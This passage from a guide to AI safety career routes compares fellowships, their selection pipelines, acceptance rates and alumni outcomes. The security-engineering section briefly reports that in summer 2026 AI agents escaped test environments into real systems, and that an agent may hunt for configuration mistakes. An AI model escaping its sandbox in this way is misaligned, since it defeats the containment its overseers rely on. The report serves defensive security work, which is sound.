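| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 6 | 2.2% |

Many applicants chose several tracks, and the table counts them in each. Someone who applied to both theory and empirical research and got an empirical place also appears among the theory offers. The true rates for the smaller tracks are therefore probably lower than shown.

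MATS forbids applicants from using a language model to write any part of the application unless a form explicitly allows it, even though a language model does the early grading. The analyst found signs that reviewers were already marking down text that a detector flagged as AI-written, and recommended a clearer policy.

### Whether the scores identify good researchers

*Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* compares applicants' scores with mentors' choices in the summer 2026 round. The analyst found that if one empirical applicant whom mentors ranked and one whom they didn't were picked at random, the ranked applicant would have the higher score 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That figure partly reflects the score's own filtering, because mentors could normally rank only people whom the score had let through. Among applicants who reached the third stage, the figure was 68%.

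Results from two small groups suggest that the score rejects some people whom mentors would want. MATS advanced 14 people because of strong coding tests, although their overall scores were too low. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced in the normal way. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind runs a separate selection process. Fourteen of his trainees failed MATS's second stage, but eight of them were still ranked, mostly through his process.

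Mentors also want different things, so no single formula can suit them all. Those in interpretability streams favoured mathematics and research skills, while those in oversight and control streams favoured software engineering and soft skills.

A mentor's ranking of applicants is only a prediction of how well they will do. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses mentors' ratings from three earlier cohorts to find out which applicants did well once they arrived. Application data explained 8% of the variation in ratings in winter 2024–25, 34% in summer 2025 and 26% in winter 2026. The commentary gives the figure as below 25% in every cohort, which is wrong for two of the three. Each calculation used only 55 to 67 fellows, so some of the apparent link between applications and ratings is probably chance.

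The best-supported finding is that applicants who scored high on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, were more likely to get in, but their mentors rated them no higher. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* checked this earlier result and found the same pattern in all three cohorts. The test may still have been useful, because MATS had already rejected many weak coders, and the differences among those who remained may have been too small to matter.

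Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect standard. Mentors score fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The scores mostly rise and fall together, so mentors may form one general impression and apply it to all four. After interviewing 23 employers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS recommended standardising these evaluations.

Publications are a more objective measure but take longer to appear. In *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, the analyst built a model for each of four cohorts. When comparing a fellow who later published with one who didn't, the models gave the higher probability to the one who published 72 to 78% of the time. But the analyst tested each model on the same fellows used to build it, which makes any model look better than it is. The cohorts had between 21 and 87 fellows, and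 for summer 2024 the 95% confidence interval ran from 54% to 88%. Some fellows had had only about six months to publish.

In the two most recent cohorts, the best predictor was the reviewers' score for previous publications. Choosing people who already publish will raise the number of papers by alumni, but we can learn little from that increase about how much MATS helped them.

None of these ratings or publications came from the summer 2026 cohort, which had barely begun. The only other check on the new score was a work test designed by Anthropic, and the score had almost no relationship with the results of the 87 applicants who took it. All 87 had already done well in selection, so the test doesn't show that the score fails across the whole applicant pool, but nobody has yet shown that the score predicts research performance.

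The analyst concludes that MATS can identify applicants who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking the strongest ones is largely guesswork. A late-stage rejection is therefore weak evidence about an applicant's ability. MATS encourages people to reapply and says it regularly accepts candidates after several attempts. Among references, those from AI safety organisations were most strongly associated with selection, so an applicant may benefit from first working with a mentor in a part-time programme.

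MATS has since changed its tests. An applicant for autumn 2026 writes in *My MATS 11.0 application experience* that the coding assessment was mostly about writing good evaluations of a language model's output rather than the usual programming puzzles. This is closer to the work fellows do, but it will take another year or two of data to show whether the new test is a better predictor.

### Why the acceptance rates differ

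MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows, which implies about 95 applicants. By summer 2025 the rate had fallen to 4.3%. The number of fellows had roughly tripled to 98, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*, but about 2,300 people had entered the first stage.

The 4.3% acceptance rate is based on everyone who entered the first stage, including people who never finished applying. Among those who completed every stage, the rate is about 7%. This agrees with *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, which reports 1,454 completed applications for that cohort and a 6.7% acceptance rate.

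In summer 2026, MATS made offers to 5.7% of applicants, not counting unfinished applications. The equivalent rate a year earlier was 6.7%, so by this measure MATS became harder to get into, though the comparison is only approximate because the application stages changed between the two rounds. The earlier rate was 4.3% if unfinished applications are included, and comparing that figure with 5.7% would make MATS seem to have become easier to get into.

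A lower acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean better fellows. One critic who runs an organisation in the field thinks the typical fellow has become worse, because MATS increasingly attracts people who want a well-paid machine learning job. He claimed that half of them could not really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. MATS disputed this and replied that many mentors mainly want people who can run experiments, and think they can learn strategy on the job.

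MATS also said that mentors' ratings had consistently risen. The selection analysis doesn't support that claim for recent cohorts, since the average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from summer 2024 to winter 2026. These ratings don't support the critic either, because mentors may judge fellows against their current peers, and many mentors may not value the knowledge he finds lacking.

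### What happened to the fellows

Three surveys and two headline claims describe what alumni did next.

| Source | Alumni covered | Answers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 survey | First four cohorts, up to summer 2023 | 72 (46%) | 78% working on alignment |
| Extension follow-up, about five months later | Spring 2024 extension | 18 of 36 (50%) | 61% working full-time on AI safety |
| 2025 survey | All cohorts up to summer 2025 and its extension | 123 (no response rate given) | Most report jobs at AI safety organisations |
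| MATS's claim in early 2026 | Alumni in general (no cut-off date given) | No published method | About 80% in AI safety; about 10% founders |
| MATS's claim in November 2026 | Alumni who finished before 2026 | No published method | 75% in AI safety |

The 78% in MATS's 2024 survey combines the 49% of respondents who had a job or internship in alignment or AI control with the 29% who were doing independent research, which may or may not come with secure funding. One respondent, or 1.4%, worked on making AI more capable. Two more alumni who did such work answered too late to be included.

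Alumni who had left the field had less reason to fill in the form, so the true share is probably below 78%. The 72 answers imply about 157 alumni. If no non-respondents worked on alignment, the share would be 36%, and if all of them did, it would be 90%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the survey alone can't narrow the range much.

The survey also asked what difference MATS had made. Of the respondents, 68% had published alignment research, most commonly as a LessWrong post, and 78% thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened otherwise. This second figure is hard to use because it combines the two answers. A few respondents described downsides. One thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their job, and another left feeling that they had no place in the AI safety community.

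Of the 18 extension fellows who answered the follow-up, 11 worked full-time on AI safety, four did some safety-related work and three had no paid work. MATS treated the unemployment as a partial failure of its career support. Six respondents were doing independent research. Most extension fellows had hoped to join a frontier company, but MATS found no clear case of any of them doing so.

The bias here could be in either direction. People without work may have preferred not to answer, or may have been keener to stay in touch with an organisation that could help them. With 18 answers, one person changes any result by almost six percentage points. Hiring has also changed a lot since MATS collected the figures in December 2024.

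The 2025 survey had 123 respondents, a little over a quarter of the about 450 people MATS had trained by the end of that year. The selection analyst warns that the survey attracted engaged and successful alumni, and suggests treating its results as an upper bound.

Its figures on employers are unreliable for another reason. For the extension that followed summer 2025, the table lists all 18 respondents as working at frontier companies and 17 of them as also working at AI safety organisations. Few people hold two such jobs, so the analyst probably misclassified some answers. The commentary also says alumni named connections and a stronger CV more often than better skills, but the table ranks research and technical skills first, with 32 mentions.

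In 2024 MATS said it was researching where each alumnus worked, since this information was usually public. If its headline figure of 80% comes from that research, it is less affected by voluntary response than the survey results are. It would still depend heavily on how staff classified people. They might count independent researchers without funding, or fail to notice that someone had left the field. MATS gives no cut-off date for the 80%, while the later figure of 75% covers alumni from before 2026. The two figures may therefore describe different groups, so the fall doesn't show that results have got worse.

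The claim about founders is easier to check because MATS lists the organisations and research teams, more than 30 in all, including Apollo Research and Timaeus. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, says it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He is also a MATS mentor, which may bias him, but few people are better placed to know. We can't tell from the 10% figure how many of the other organisations would have existed without MATS, or how many have lasted.

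All five figures lack a comparison group, as does BlueDot's study of its 2022 course. The 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list could provide one, because mentors had ranked them too. MATS could follow those who never got a place and see how many find safety jobs. MATS concedes in its job advertisement that its understanding of its own impact is "still more qualitative than it should be" and asks for someone to measure what difference the programme makes.

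### Other full-time fellowships

Pivotal, ERA, Astra and PIBBSS offer similar full-time research with a mentor, but they suit somewhat different people.

| Fellowship | Place | Length | Intended participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Berkeley or London | 10–12 weeks, plus 6–12 months for most | People with research experience, usually at postgraduate level, or a policy background |
| Pivotal | London | 9 weeks, plus up to 6 months | People who want a research or policy career in AI safety |
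| ERA | Cambridge, UK | About 8–10 weeks | Early-career researchers in technical safety or governance |
| Astra | Berkeley | 3–6 months | People ready to move into full-time AI safety work |
| PIBBSS | Varies | About 3 months | Researchers from fields such as biology, physics or the social sciences |

All five pay a stipend, but the amounts change from round to round. Free housing in Berkeley or London can be worth more than a difference in pay, so it helps to compare the whole package.

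Pivotal has about 25 fellows at a time, far fewer than MATS, and they work at LISA. It typically accepts about 3% of applicants, so it is no easier to get into than MATS. Pivotal says a good match with a particular mentor can matter more than a fellow's general background. In a recent cohort, about 90% of fellows who applied for an extension got one. Fellows rate the programme 8.8 out of 10, compared with 9.4 for MATS, but Pivotal warns that satisfaction scores are easy to manipulate and don't measure research impact.

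Constellation runs Astra from its shared office, so fellows work near people from several potential employers. PIBBSS, now part of Principles of Intelligence, was designed for researchers who study intelligent behaviour in natural and social systems. It may suit a neuroscientist whose experience would count as "distant" under MATS's formula.

Because each of these programmes rejects most applicants, it makes sense to apply to several. Timing can be as big an obstacle as selection. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, notes that many of the coming winter's programmes had closed by October, and recommends filling in expression-of-interest forms for the next round.

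## Routes for engineers, with the Anthropic Fellows Program as the case

MATS and similar fellowships favour people with research experience, but much AI safety work is engineering. In 2021 an Anthropic employee wrote in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* that a shortage of great engineers was holding back the company's safety work. The employee claimed that anyone who could write a substantial addition to a major machine learning library could get an interview straight away.

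Employers now seem to want more than that. In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers said they struggle most to find people who can lead work independently and care deeply about AI risk. They look for engineers who can make good design decisions about complex systems such as databases and machine learning pipelines.

### What safety engineers do

| Work | What it involves | What a working engineer often knows already | What is often new |
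|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation software | Building tasks, running a model on them and scoring the results | Testing, APIs, isolating untrusted programs | Statistics, designing a fair test |
| Large experiments | Running many versions of a model or method and tracking the results | Distributed computing, data pipelines, monitoring | Training models on many processors, experimental design |
| Training code | Keeping the training software and its scoring correct as colleagues change them | Debugging, code review, release management | Reinforcement learning, how scoring errors change a model's behaviour |
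| Model security | Stopping intruders, insiders or the model itself from copying or misusing it | Access control, network monitoring, incident response | How researchers store, train and run large models |

When ordinary software breaks, it usually crashes or gives a visibly wrong answer, but a bug in machine learning code may only make the model slightly worse, or make a weak method look good. Engineers who move into safety therefore have to learn to distrust a program that runs without errors, and to check its results against a simple baseline.

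*How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) defines a skilled machine learning engineer as someone who can build and train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, from scratch. They can turn a written description of a method into working code and find out why training went wrong. They can also read research papers and explain their progress clearly. A good web developer can probably do the last of these already, but may need months of practice for the others.

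### How the Anthropic Fellows Program works

Anthropic launched the programme in March 2025 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, aimed mainly at mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into safety research. It now lasts four months and has several cohorts a year. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists tracks in safety, security, machine learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy.

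Faster training software and better reinforcement learning can make models more capable as well as safer. Applicants to the machine learning systems and reinforcement learning tracks who want to work only on safety should ask what the projects are for.

For the cohorts that started in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered fellows a weekly stipend of $3,850 in the United States, £2,310 in Britain and C$4,300 in Canada. The American rate is about $96 an hour for a 40-hour week, roughly three times the MATS stipend for summer 2026. Fellows also get about $15,000 a month for computing, or $60,000 over four months, which is five times what MATS gave its summer fellows. An engineer with a family or a mortgage may therefore be able to take this fellowship but not one that pays less.

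Fellows can work from shared offices in Berkeley or London, or remotely from anywhere in the US, Britain or Canada. They must already have the right to work full-time in the country they work from, because Anthropic sponsors visas for permanent staff but not for fellows. MATS can arrange a visa for Berkeley, so it is the better option for many people from other countries.

Constellation, which runs the Berkeley office, handles the applications. Selection has three parts:

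1. an application and a check of references;
2. technical assessments and interviews;
3. a discussion of research.

Applicants must be fluent in Python, but Anthropic does not require a doctorate, published papers or previous machine learning experience. It does look for people who would be interested in a permanent job there.

Anthropic's researchers propose projects, and fellows choose one and shape it with their mentor. Projects aim for a public result such as a paper, and many also produce software. Some fellows worked on Petri, a tool for testing alignment. Others wrote open-source software that partly traces the internal steps a model takes to reach an answer and lets outside researchers change an internal feature to see how the output responds.

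Some projects have contributed directly to Anthropic's safeguards. One fellow developed a way to block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples, and Anthropic calls this method a key component of the protections it built for its more dangerous models.

### What became of the fellows

In its advertisement for the May and July cohorts, Anthropic claimed that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers and over 40% had received a full-time offer from the company. Some may have declined their offers, so the share who joined could be lower. If the pilot had 10 to 15 fellows as planned, "over 40%" of that cohort could be as few as five to seven people.

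Anthropic has since published figures for a larger group of more than 200 people who have taken part since early 2025. Over 65% have published work from their fellowship, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work full-time on safety at Anthropic. If nearly all of the 200 have finished, 35% is about 70 people.

The share of fellows who publish may have fallen as the programme grew, but the two sets of figures don't establish this. Recent fellows have had less time to publish, and "produced papers" may include drafts that never appeared. The fall from 40% to 35% is even less informative, because the first figure counts offers and the second counts people who joined.

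Anthropic hired 35% of fellows, which is still a high rate for a four-month programme. This makes the fellowship a serious route into the company, but the hiring rate doesn't measure how much it changed anyone's career. Anthropic selects people who are good at research and interested in working there, then watches them work. Some of them could probably have got a job at Anthropic by applying directly.

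Like the figures from BlueDot and MATS, these have no comparison group, so they don't include how many rejected applicants found safety jobs elsewhere. Applicants would also benefit from knowing how many people apply, since a 35% chance of a job after the fellowship means little unless they also know their chance of getting in.

### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI (2026) started a pilot of its own fellowship in September. The table compares the two programmes.

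| | Anthropic Fellows Program | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, several cohorts a year | 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 |
| Place | Berkeley, London or remote | Berkeley or remote |
| Access | Mainly public APIs and open-source models | API credits, but no internal systems |
| Expected output | A public result, such as a paper | A substantial result, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset |
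| Prospect of a job | No guarantee; over 35% of past fellows joined | OpenAI's announcement mentions no job offers |

The difference in access is smaller than it may seem, because Anthropic's fellows also work mostly with tools that outsiders can use, with exceptions such as the experiment by Chen and colleagues on an early version of Opus 4.8. An engineer won't learn much in either programme about how a company trains and protects its models. After interviewing employers in late 2025, MATS Research recommended, among other things, giving trainees access to production codebases, which would address this gap.

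OpenAI accepts a wider range of backgrounds, including social science and privacy, and a benchmark or dataset may suit an engineer better than a paper. OpenAI's first fellows won't finish until February, so nobody can yet compare results. On current evidence, Anthropic's programme is the better choice for someone who mainly wants a job at the company running the fellowship.

The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* points out that OpenAI announced the programme hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two safety teams. The timing doesn't make the fellowship less useful to fellows, but without access to internal systems they can't do the work of a team inside the company.

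Engineers can work with Google DeepMind's researchers through MATS, where Neel Nanda chooses and trains his own group. This gives them a mentor at the company, but MATS's results don't show how likely they are to get a job there.

### Learning machine learning at ARENA

Many software engineers need to learn machine learning before they can compete for these fellowships. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches it in a full-time course of four to five weeks at the LISA office in London. Participants spend most of the day programming in pairs, with teaching assistants available to help. They build models from scratch, reproduce results from well-known papers and finish with their own project.

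The table shows the curriculum for May and June 2026. ARENA asked the 26 people who finished to rate their skills out of 10 before and after the course. They also estimated how long each week's material would have taken them to learn alone.

| Week | Subject | Average self-rating | Estimated time alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (optional) | Neural networks and PyTorch, the standard software for building them | 5.7 to 8.0 for neural networks | 2.6 weeks |
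| 2 | Transformers and interpretability | 3.7 to 6.3 | 2.4 weeks |
| 3 | Reinforcement learning | 3.0 to 6.0 | 3.3 weeks |
| 4 | Evaluations | 3.7 to 7.3 | 1.3 weeks |
| 5 | Final project and career advice | Not rated | Not estimated |

Self-ratings are weak evidence of skill, since people who have just spent five weeks on a subject tend to feel better at it. Narrower questions are more informative. Confidence in building an agent with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, rose from 2.9 to 7.6, much more than confidence in reinforcement learning overall. Participants seem to have learned specific skills without concluding that they had mastered the field, which is about what one would expect from a good course of this length.

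Participants estimated that they could have covered the evaluations week almost as fast alone, which suggests an engineer could learn that material at home. Some found that week's exercises less polished than the rest. Teaching seems to have saved the most time on reinforcement learning. One participant thought the main benefit was structure and motivation rather than speed.

ARENA's results on jobs are less impressive than they look. Six of the 26 participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety by the end of the course, but all six had their offers before it began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which came about because the participants were at LISA. ARENA calls these outcomes "exceptional" in its summary, but the data don't justify that. The last day of the course is too early to measure careers, so ARENA would learn far more by surveying the same people again after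 a year.

Evidence from earlier courses is mostly a list of where alumni went to work. ARENA says alumni have become safety engineers at Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute, but doesn't say how many. One alumna, Liza Tennant, is now a researcher at Google DeepMind.

The course has also become harder to get into. ARENA had about 370 applications for the course in January and February 2026, and 571 for the next one. Its report on the later course lists 30 offers in one place and 35 in another, so the acceptance rate was 5 or 6%. ARENA uses a coding test and interviews to assess applicants' Python skills, and also selects for how likely they are to work on safety instead of general AI development.

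Seven of the 29 participants in the January course were working as software engineers, compared with one of the 26 in the May course, although four of those 26 had at least a year of software engineering experience. Eight of the May participants were already doing AI safety work or had come from another fellowship. The groups are small, so the drop may be chance, but an engineer applying now can expect to compete with doctoral students and people who already know the field.

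People who can't leave their jobs have fewer options. *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* describes one model, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, a 14-week part-time programme held on Saturdays in Australia.

### Security engineers

Security engineers have less to learn than most other newcomers, and demand for them may be growing. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of posts and documents on hiring, finds plenty of programmes for young researchers but says the field might need more people in AI security. In spring 2026, Anthropic temporarily moved product engineers to security work, which suggests that it was short of security engineers.

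Preventing theft is the most familiar part of the job. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards and retrain it to remove its refusals. A security engineer limits who can reach the weights, keeps records of access and watches for unusually large transfers out of the network. This is like protecting any valuable file, except that many machines need a copy to serve customers, and researchers need to work with the weights every day.

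A security breach can also come from the model itself. In the incidents of summer 2026, AI agents got out of test environments and into real computer systems. An engineer who builds such an environment has to assume that the agent inside will look for configuration mistakes and may find one that a human tester would miss. Experience isolating malware for analysis is useful here, though malware usually can't reason about its surroundings.

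A third kind of work is testing what cyberattacks models can carry out. The UK AI Security Institute needs people who can build realistic networks like "The Last Ones" and judge whether a model's attack would work against a defended company. Someone who has tested companies' defences professionally already knows most of this, and mainly has to learn how to run many attempts and interpret the success rate.

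Anthropic's security track supports research on how AI affects cyberattack and defence. Anthropic reports that fellows built agents that found weaknesses worth $4.6 million in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. The agents also found two previously unknown weaknesses. Such work can warn defenders, but thieves could also use a tool that finds weaknesses automatically.

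Anthropic says the security fellows also work mainly with outside tools. The fellowship therefore suits a security engineer who wants to do research or publish. It offers little practice in protecting a company's own model weights, so an experienced engineer who wants to do that would probably do better to apply for an ordinary security job at an AI company. The safety and security tracks share an admissions process, but applicants can choose only one.

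### Hiring engineers through consultancies

Funders could pay firms that already employ engineers instead of training engineers one at a time. Schons and colleagues tested this idea with money from Coefficient Giving. According to MxSchons' *Nepenthe*, it came out of an earlier project in which 48 experts proposed 208 ways to reduce AI risk. Many of them seemed to lack engineers more than ideas or money.

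Schons and colleagues first looked for IT consultancies that offer machine learning services. They screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403, which together employ about 3.3 million people. They then estimated how many of those people met their definition of a skilled machine learning engineer:

1. Two reviewers read 585 LinkedIn profiles and judged that 153 of them met the definition.
2. The team used these profiles to choose three keyword filters and three language models that could make the same judgement automatically.
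3. A statistical model combined the six verdicts, allowing for filters and language models that make the same mistakes.
4. The model also used a starting assumption about how common such people are, from 10% in firms with fewer than 100 employees to 0.1% in those with more than 10,000.
5. The team repeated the calculation 1,000 times on resampled data to find the range of uncertainty.

The central estimate of 1,121 people, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165, is nearly twice the LessWrong count of technical staff in the whole field. However, these consultants have the skills but may have no interest in AI safety.

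Even the wide interval may be too narrow, because the result depends heavily on the starting assumptions. On the test profiles, the combined method found 79% of the skilled people and wrongly accepted 7% of the others. If only one employee in 1,000 is skilled, about 99 of every 100 people the method accepts will be mistakes. The statistical model corrects for these mistakes, but the correction relies on the assumption that 0.1% of employees are skilled.

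The team also tried the method on well-known AI companies. Three language models each identified between 397 and 845 suitable people at OpenAI, but the final estimate was 96. For Anthropic, where the team had only keyword counts, the estimate was nine out of 2,000. Schons and colleagues acknowledge that some of these results are implausibly low, and explain that they chose their assumptions for consultancies. Those assumptions could also make the method miss people at small specialist firms, where skilled staff may be unusually common. The team also had only keyword counts for many of the largest consultancies.

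The work trial is better evidence that useful firms exist. The team approached 97 companies, received 20 applications and invited eight to a three-day trial in July and August 2025. Each company supplied the equivalent of two full-time people, who had to program a method for making a model forget selected information in stages, then add it to existing research software. Two researchers scored the code, the experiments and the communication.

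Three companies scored above 90% and got a recommendation. Two got a conditional recommendation, and three got none. The companies' usual rates ranged from $45 to $350 an hour, although two did the trial for free.

Three excellent results out of eight is encouraging, but the eight consultancies had already passed an application process, so a funder who picked one at random would probably do worse. The trial is also weak evidence about the headcount, because 57 of the 97 companies approached were not among the 403. No group of safety researchers did the same task for comparison.

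GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 attempted it eight times each and scored only 30 to 40%. Schons and colleagues concluded that good consultancies could do work that AI could not. That comparison is out of date, judging by the automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested a year later. A funder would need to repeat the trial with current models before paying $350 an hour.

Small consultancies often lacked spare staff, while large ones wanted bigger contracts. Even the best wanted an outsider, such as a senior alignment researcher, to set the direction and define the results. Consultancies could therefore help a research leader who has money and a clear plan but too few engineers. They would help the wider field less, because senior researchers are already in short supply, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*.

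## Routes into policy, with GovAI as the case

Someone who wants a job in AI policy has to show employers good judgement and clear writing, and a research fellowship is one way to do so. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) hosted 81 people on such fellowships in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). GovAI began at Yale University in 2016 and is now an independent think tank with offices in London and Washington.

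### Four kinds of policy work

| Work | Typical tasks | What it asks for | Location and legal limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy research | Study a question and publish advice | Clear writing, sound reasoning, a relevant specialism; often graduate study or professional experience | Usually London, Washington or Brussels; right to work or a visa |
| Government service | Brief decision-makers, draft laws, apply rules | Knowledge of the institution, discretion, patience with slow processes | Usually the capital; often citizenship, sometimes a security clearance |
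| Advocacy | Persuade politicians and the public to support a measure | Speaking and writing for non-experts, working with opponents, accepting partial wins | Usually the capital for lobbying; few formal requirements |
| Company policy | Write safety rules, comply with laws, deal with governments | Legal or policy experience, understanding of how the company develops models | Near a company office; right to work |

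These jobs differ most in how freely people can say what they think. A researcher can publish an unwelcome conclusion, while a civil servant has to carry out the government's decision even after arguing against it. Advocates start with a measure they want, such as a halt to superintelligence, and seek support for it. Company staff can see how their employer works, but they help to shape rules in which it has a commercial interest.

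For example, in his policy research at GovAI in 2025, Luca Righetti used historical cases, expert estimates and forecasting methods to work out what companies' tests for biological misuse imply about the risk of an attack. In one scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. Righetti estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year.

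Those figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the result depends heavily on how bad a very rare event would be. Eleven reviewers reached similar central estimates but were all highly uncertain. Even a rough estimate like this helps a government compare the cost of a safeguard with the harm it might prevent.

Citizenship limits government careers more than formal credentials do. Most jobs in US federal agencies are open only to American citizens, and non-citizens can get security clearances only in rare cases. The European Commission normally hires only citizens of EU countries. Foreigners who want to influence American policy can still work at a think tank if they have the right to work in the United States.

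### GovAI's three-month fellowships

GovAI runs fellowships in London and Washington, each with a winter and a summer round. Fellows on the research track work full-time in the office for 12 weeks on a topic they choose (GovAI, *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*). GovAI pairs each fellow with a supervisor from its staff or network, and fellows spend two weeks exploring the field before settling on a proposal. They might produce a report, journal article, newspaper opinion piece or blog post.

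Fellows also attend seminars, question experts and comment on one another's drafts. Research managers support them, as at MATS, and in Washington each manager looks after about ten fellows. In 2026 GovAI added an applied track in London for people whose projects are not research, such as communications or event staff.

GovAI's London fellows get £12,000 (£1,000 a week), less than half what Anthropic pays its fellows in Britain, and GovAI can sponsor their visas. The *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* offers $21,000 but no visa sponsorship, so applicants must already have the right to work in the United States. GovAI may let congressional staff and think-tank researchers in Washington join part-time.

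Neither office requires a degree. Applicants submit a written application, and those who pass the first review take a 20-minute test of abstract reasoning. The remaining candidates do a paid work test, followed by an interview and reference checks. GovAI looks for even-handed writing, relevant expertise, judgement about which questions are worth studying, and openness to feedback.

### How hard it is to get in

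GovAI reports that applications rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025. If all 18,000 had been for that year's 81 fellowship places, about one in 220 would have succeeded. The real rate is almost certainly higher, because GovAI also recruits for research and operations jobs and doesn't say which programmes the total covers.

According to a second-hand report, 1,300 people applied for the winter 2026 fellowship in London, but GovAI's call for applications and its summary of the cohort give no number. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents 36 fellows, which would make the acceptance rate about 2.8%. Three rounds of 1,300 applicants would bring in only about 3,900 applications, so the total of 18,000 probably includes applications for other posts.

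An acceptance rate of 2.8% is close to Pivotal's 3%. The number of fellows is slightly uncertain, because the director's introduction to the annual report gives 74 for 2025 instead of 81.

### Longer posts and part-time courses

Research Scholars spend a year on salary at GovAI, where they can write papers, advise policymakers or start a project. They usually meet a supervisor every week or two, and also have support from a second mentor and a research manager (GovAI, *Research Scholar*). In July 2026 GovAI advertised the post at £75,000 to £103,500 a year (GovAI, *Research Scholar*, 2026). The organisation can sponsor visas in Britain but only in exceptional cases in the United States.

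GovAI had 15 scholars in 2025. One of them, Amelia Michael, compared the cost of a large data centre in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. She found similar totals, which suggests that cost alone does not explain why American companies are moving there. Her figures are provisional because nobody had yet built a data centre of that size in the Emirates.

Some scholars also work inside an institution for part of the year. GovAI has lent staff to the British science department and to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments. GovAI offers a separate one-year post to people who want to found an organisation.

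GovAI's part-time courses are much smaller commitments. In 2025, 16 people completed a 12-week remote course on AI policy. GovAI also runs a free American course that takes five hours a week and covers subjects such as chips, national security and proposed state laws. Participants can list it on a CV only if they attend nine of the 12 sessions, write a memo or opinion piece, and pass an oral exam, so an employer can learn more from that CV entry than from an ordinary certificate. The American course is open only to people already in government or at think tanks, so it helps them specialise in AI but doesn't help outsiders enter policy work.

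### What GovAI's fellows did next

GovAI reports that about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are studying, in temporary posts or working in another field. GovAI counts AI safety work outside governance as another field, so its definition of success is narrower than that of MATS, which reports that 75% of its alumni work in some area of AI safety.

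The 60% figure is weak evidence about the current programme. When GovAI published it, nobody from the 2025 cohorts had been out of the programme for a year, so it must describe earlier fellows, who were far fewer. GovAI had about 36 fellows in 2024, and its first Washington cohort started only in October 2025. GovAI doesn't give the number of alumni behind the figure or explain how it traced them. It has since built a database of alumni careers, which should allow a better estimate.

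Calvin Duff's career shows how people combine these programmes. He spent ten years in the British Foreign Office, including a posting as vice consul in Hong Kong, and learned Cantonese and written Chinese. At GovAI in winter 2026 he studied how Chinese internet users discuss Western essays on transformative AI. He then became a senior fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, according to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*.

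Claire Dennis began with the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, then worked with the United Nations and the US government. She later became a Research Scholar at GovAI, where she was lead author on a paper about how countries could share the benefits of AI. She now works on AI governance at Microsoft, according to ERA's *Alumni outcomes*.

Duff's next step was another temporary post, which GovAI would not count among its 60%. Dennis got a company job after several posts, so it is hard to credit any one of them. ERA also chose her profile as an example of success. Both cases show that a three-month fellowship can be one step among several, even for people who already have impressive experience.

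### Placements inside government

A placement programme finds its participants a job in an institution and often pays their salary. The largest in AI policy is the Horizon Fellowship in Washington, which also covers biotechnology and other emerging technologies. Fellows work for a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank. The table compares the Horizon Fellowship with the main research fellowships.

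| Programme | Length | Pay | Who can apply | Published outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 1–2 years | $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for junior fellows (2026) | People with technical expertise, including recent graduates; no policy experience needed | All fellows placed; "a large majority" of alumni stay in policy |
| GovAI, London | 3 months | £12,000 | Anyone; visas available | About 60% of earlier alumni in longer-term governance jobs after a year |
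| GovAI, Washington | 3 months | $21,000 | People with the right to work in the US, including undergraduates | Too recent for the 60% figure |
| IAPS | 3 months | $15,000, or $22,000 for senior fellows | Undergraduates to senior experts; a two-week stay in Washington is compulsory | Profiles of fellows |

The IAPS terms come from Opportunities for Youth's *Fully Funded AI Policy Fellowship 2025* (2026). IAPS lets fellows work remotely after the first two weeks, so it may suit someone who can't move. The information on Horizon's pay comes from *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, an automatically generated summary. It also claims that over 90% of alumni move into full-time government jobs, but Horizon itself is more cautious.

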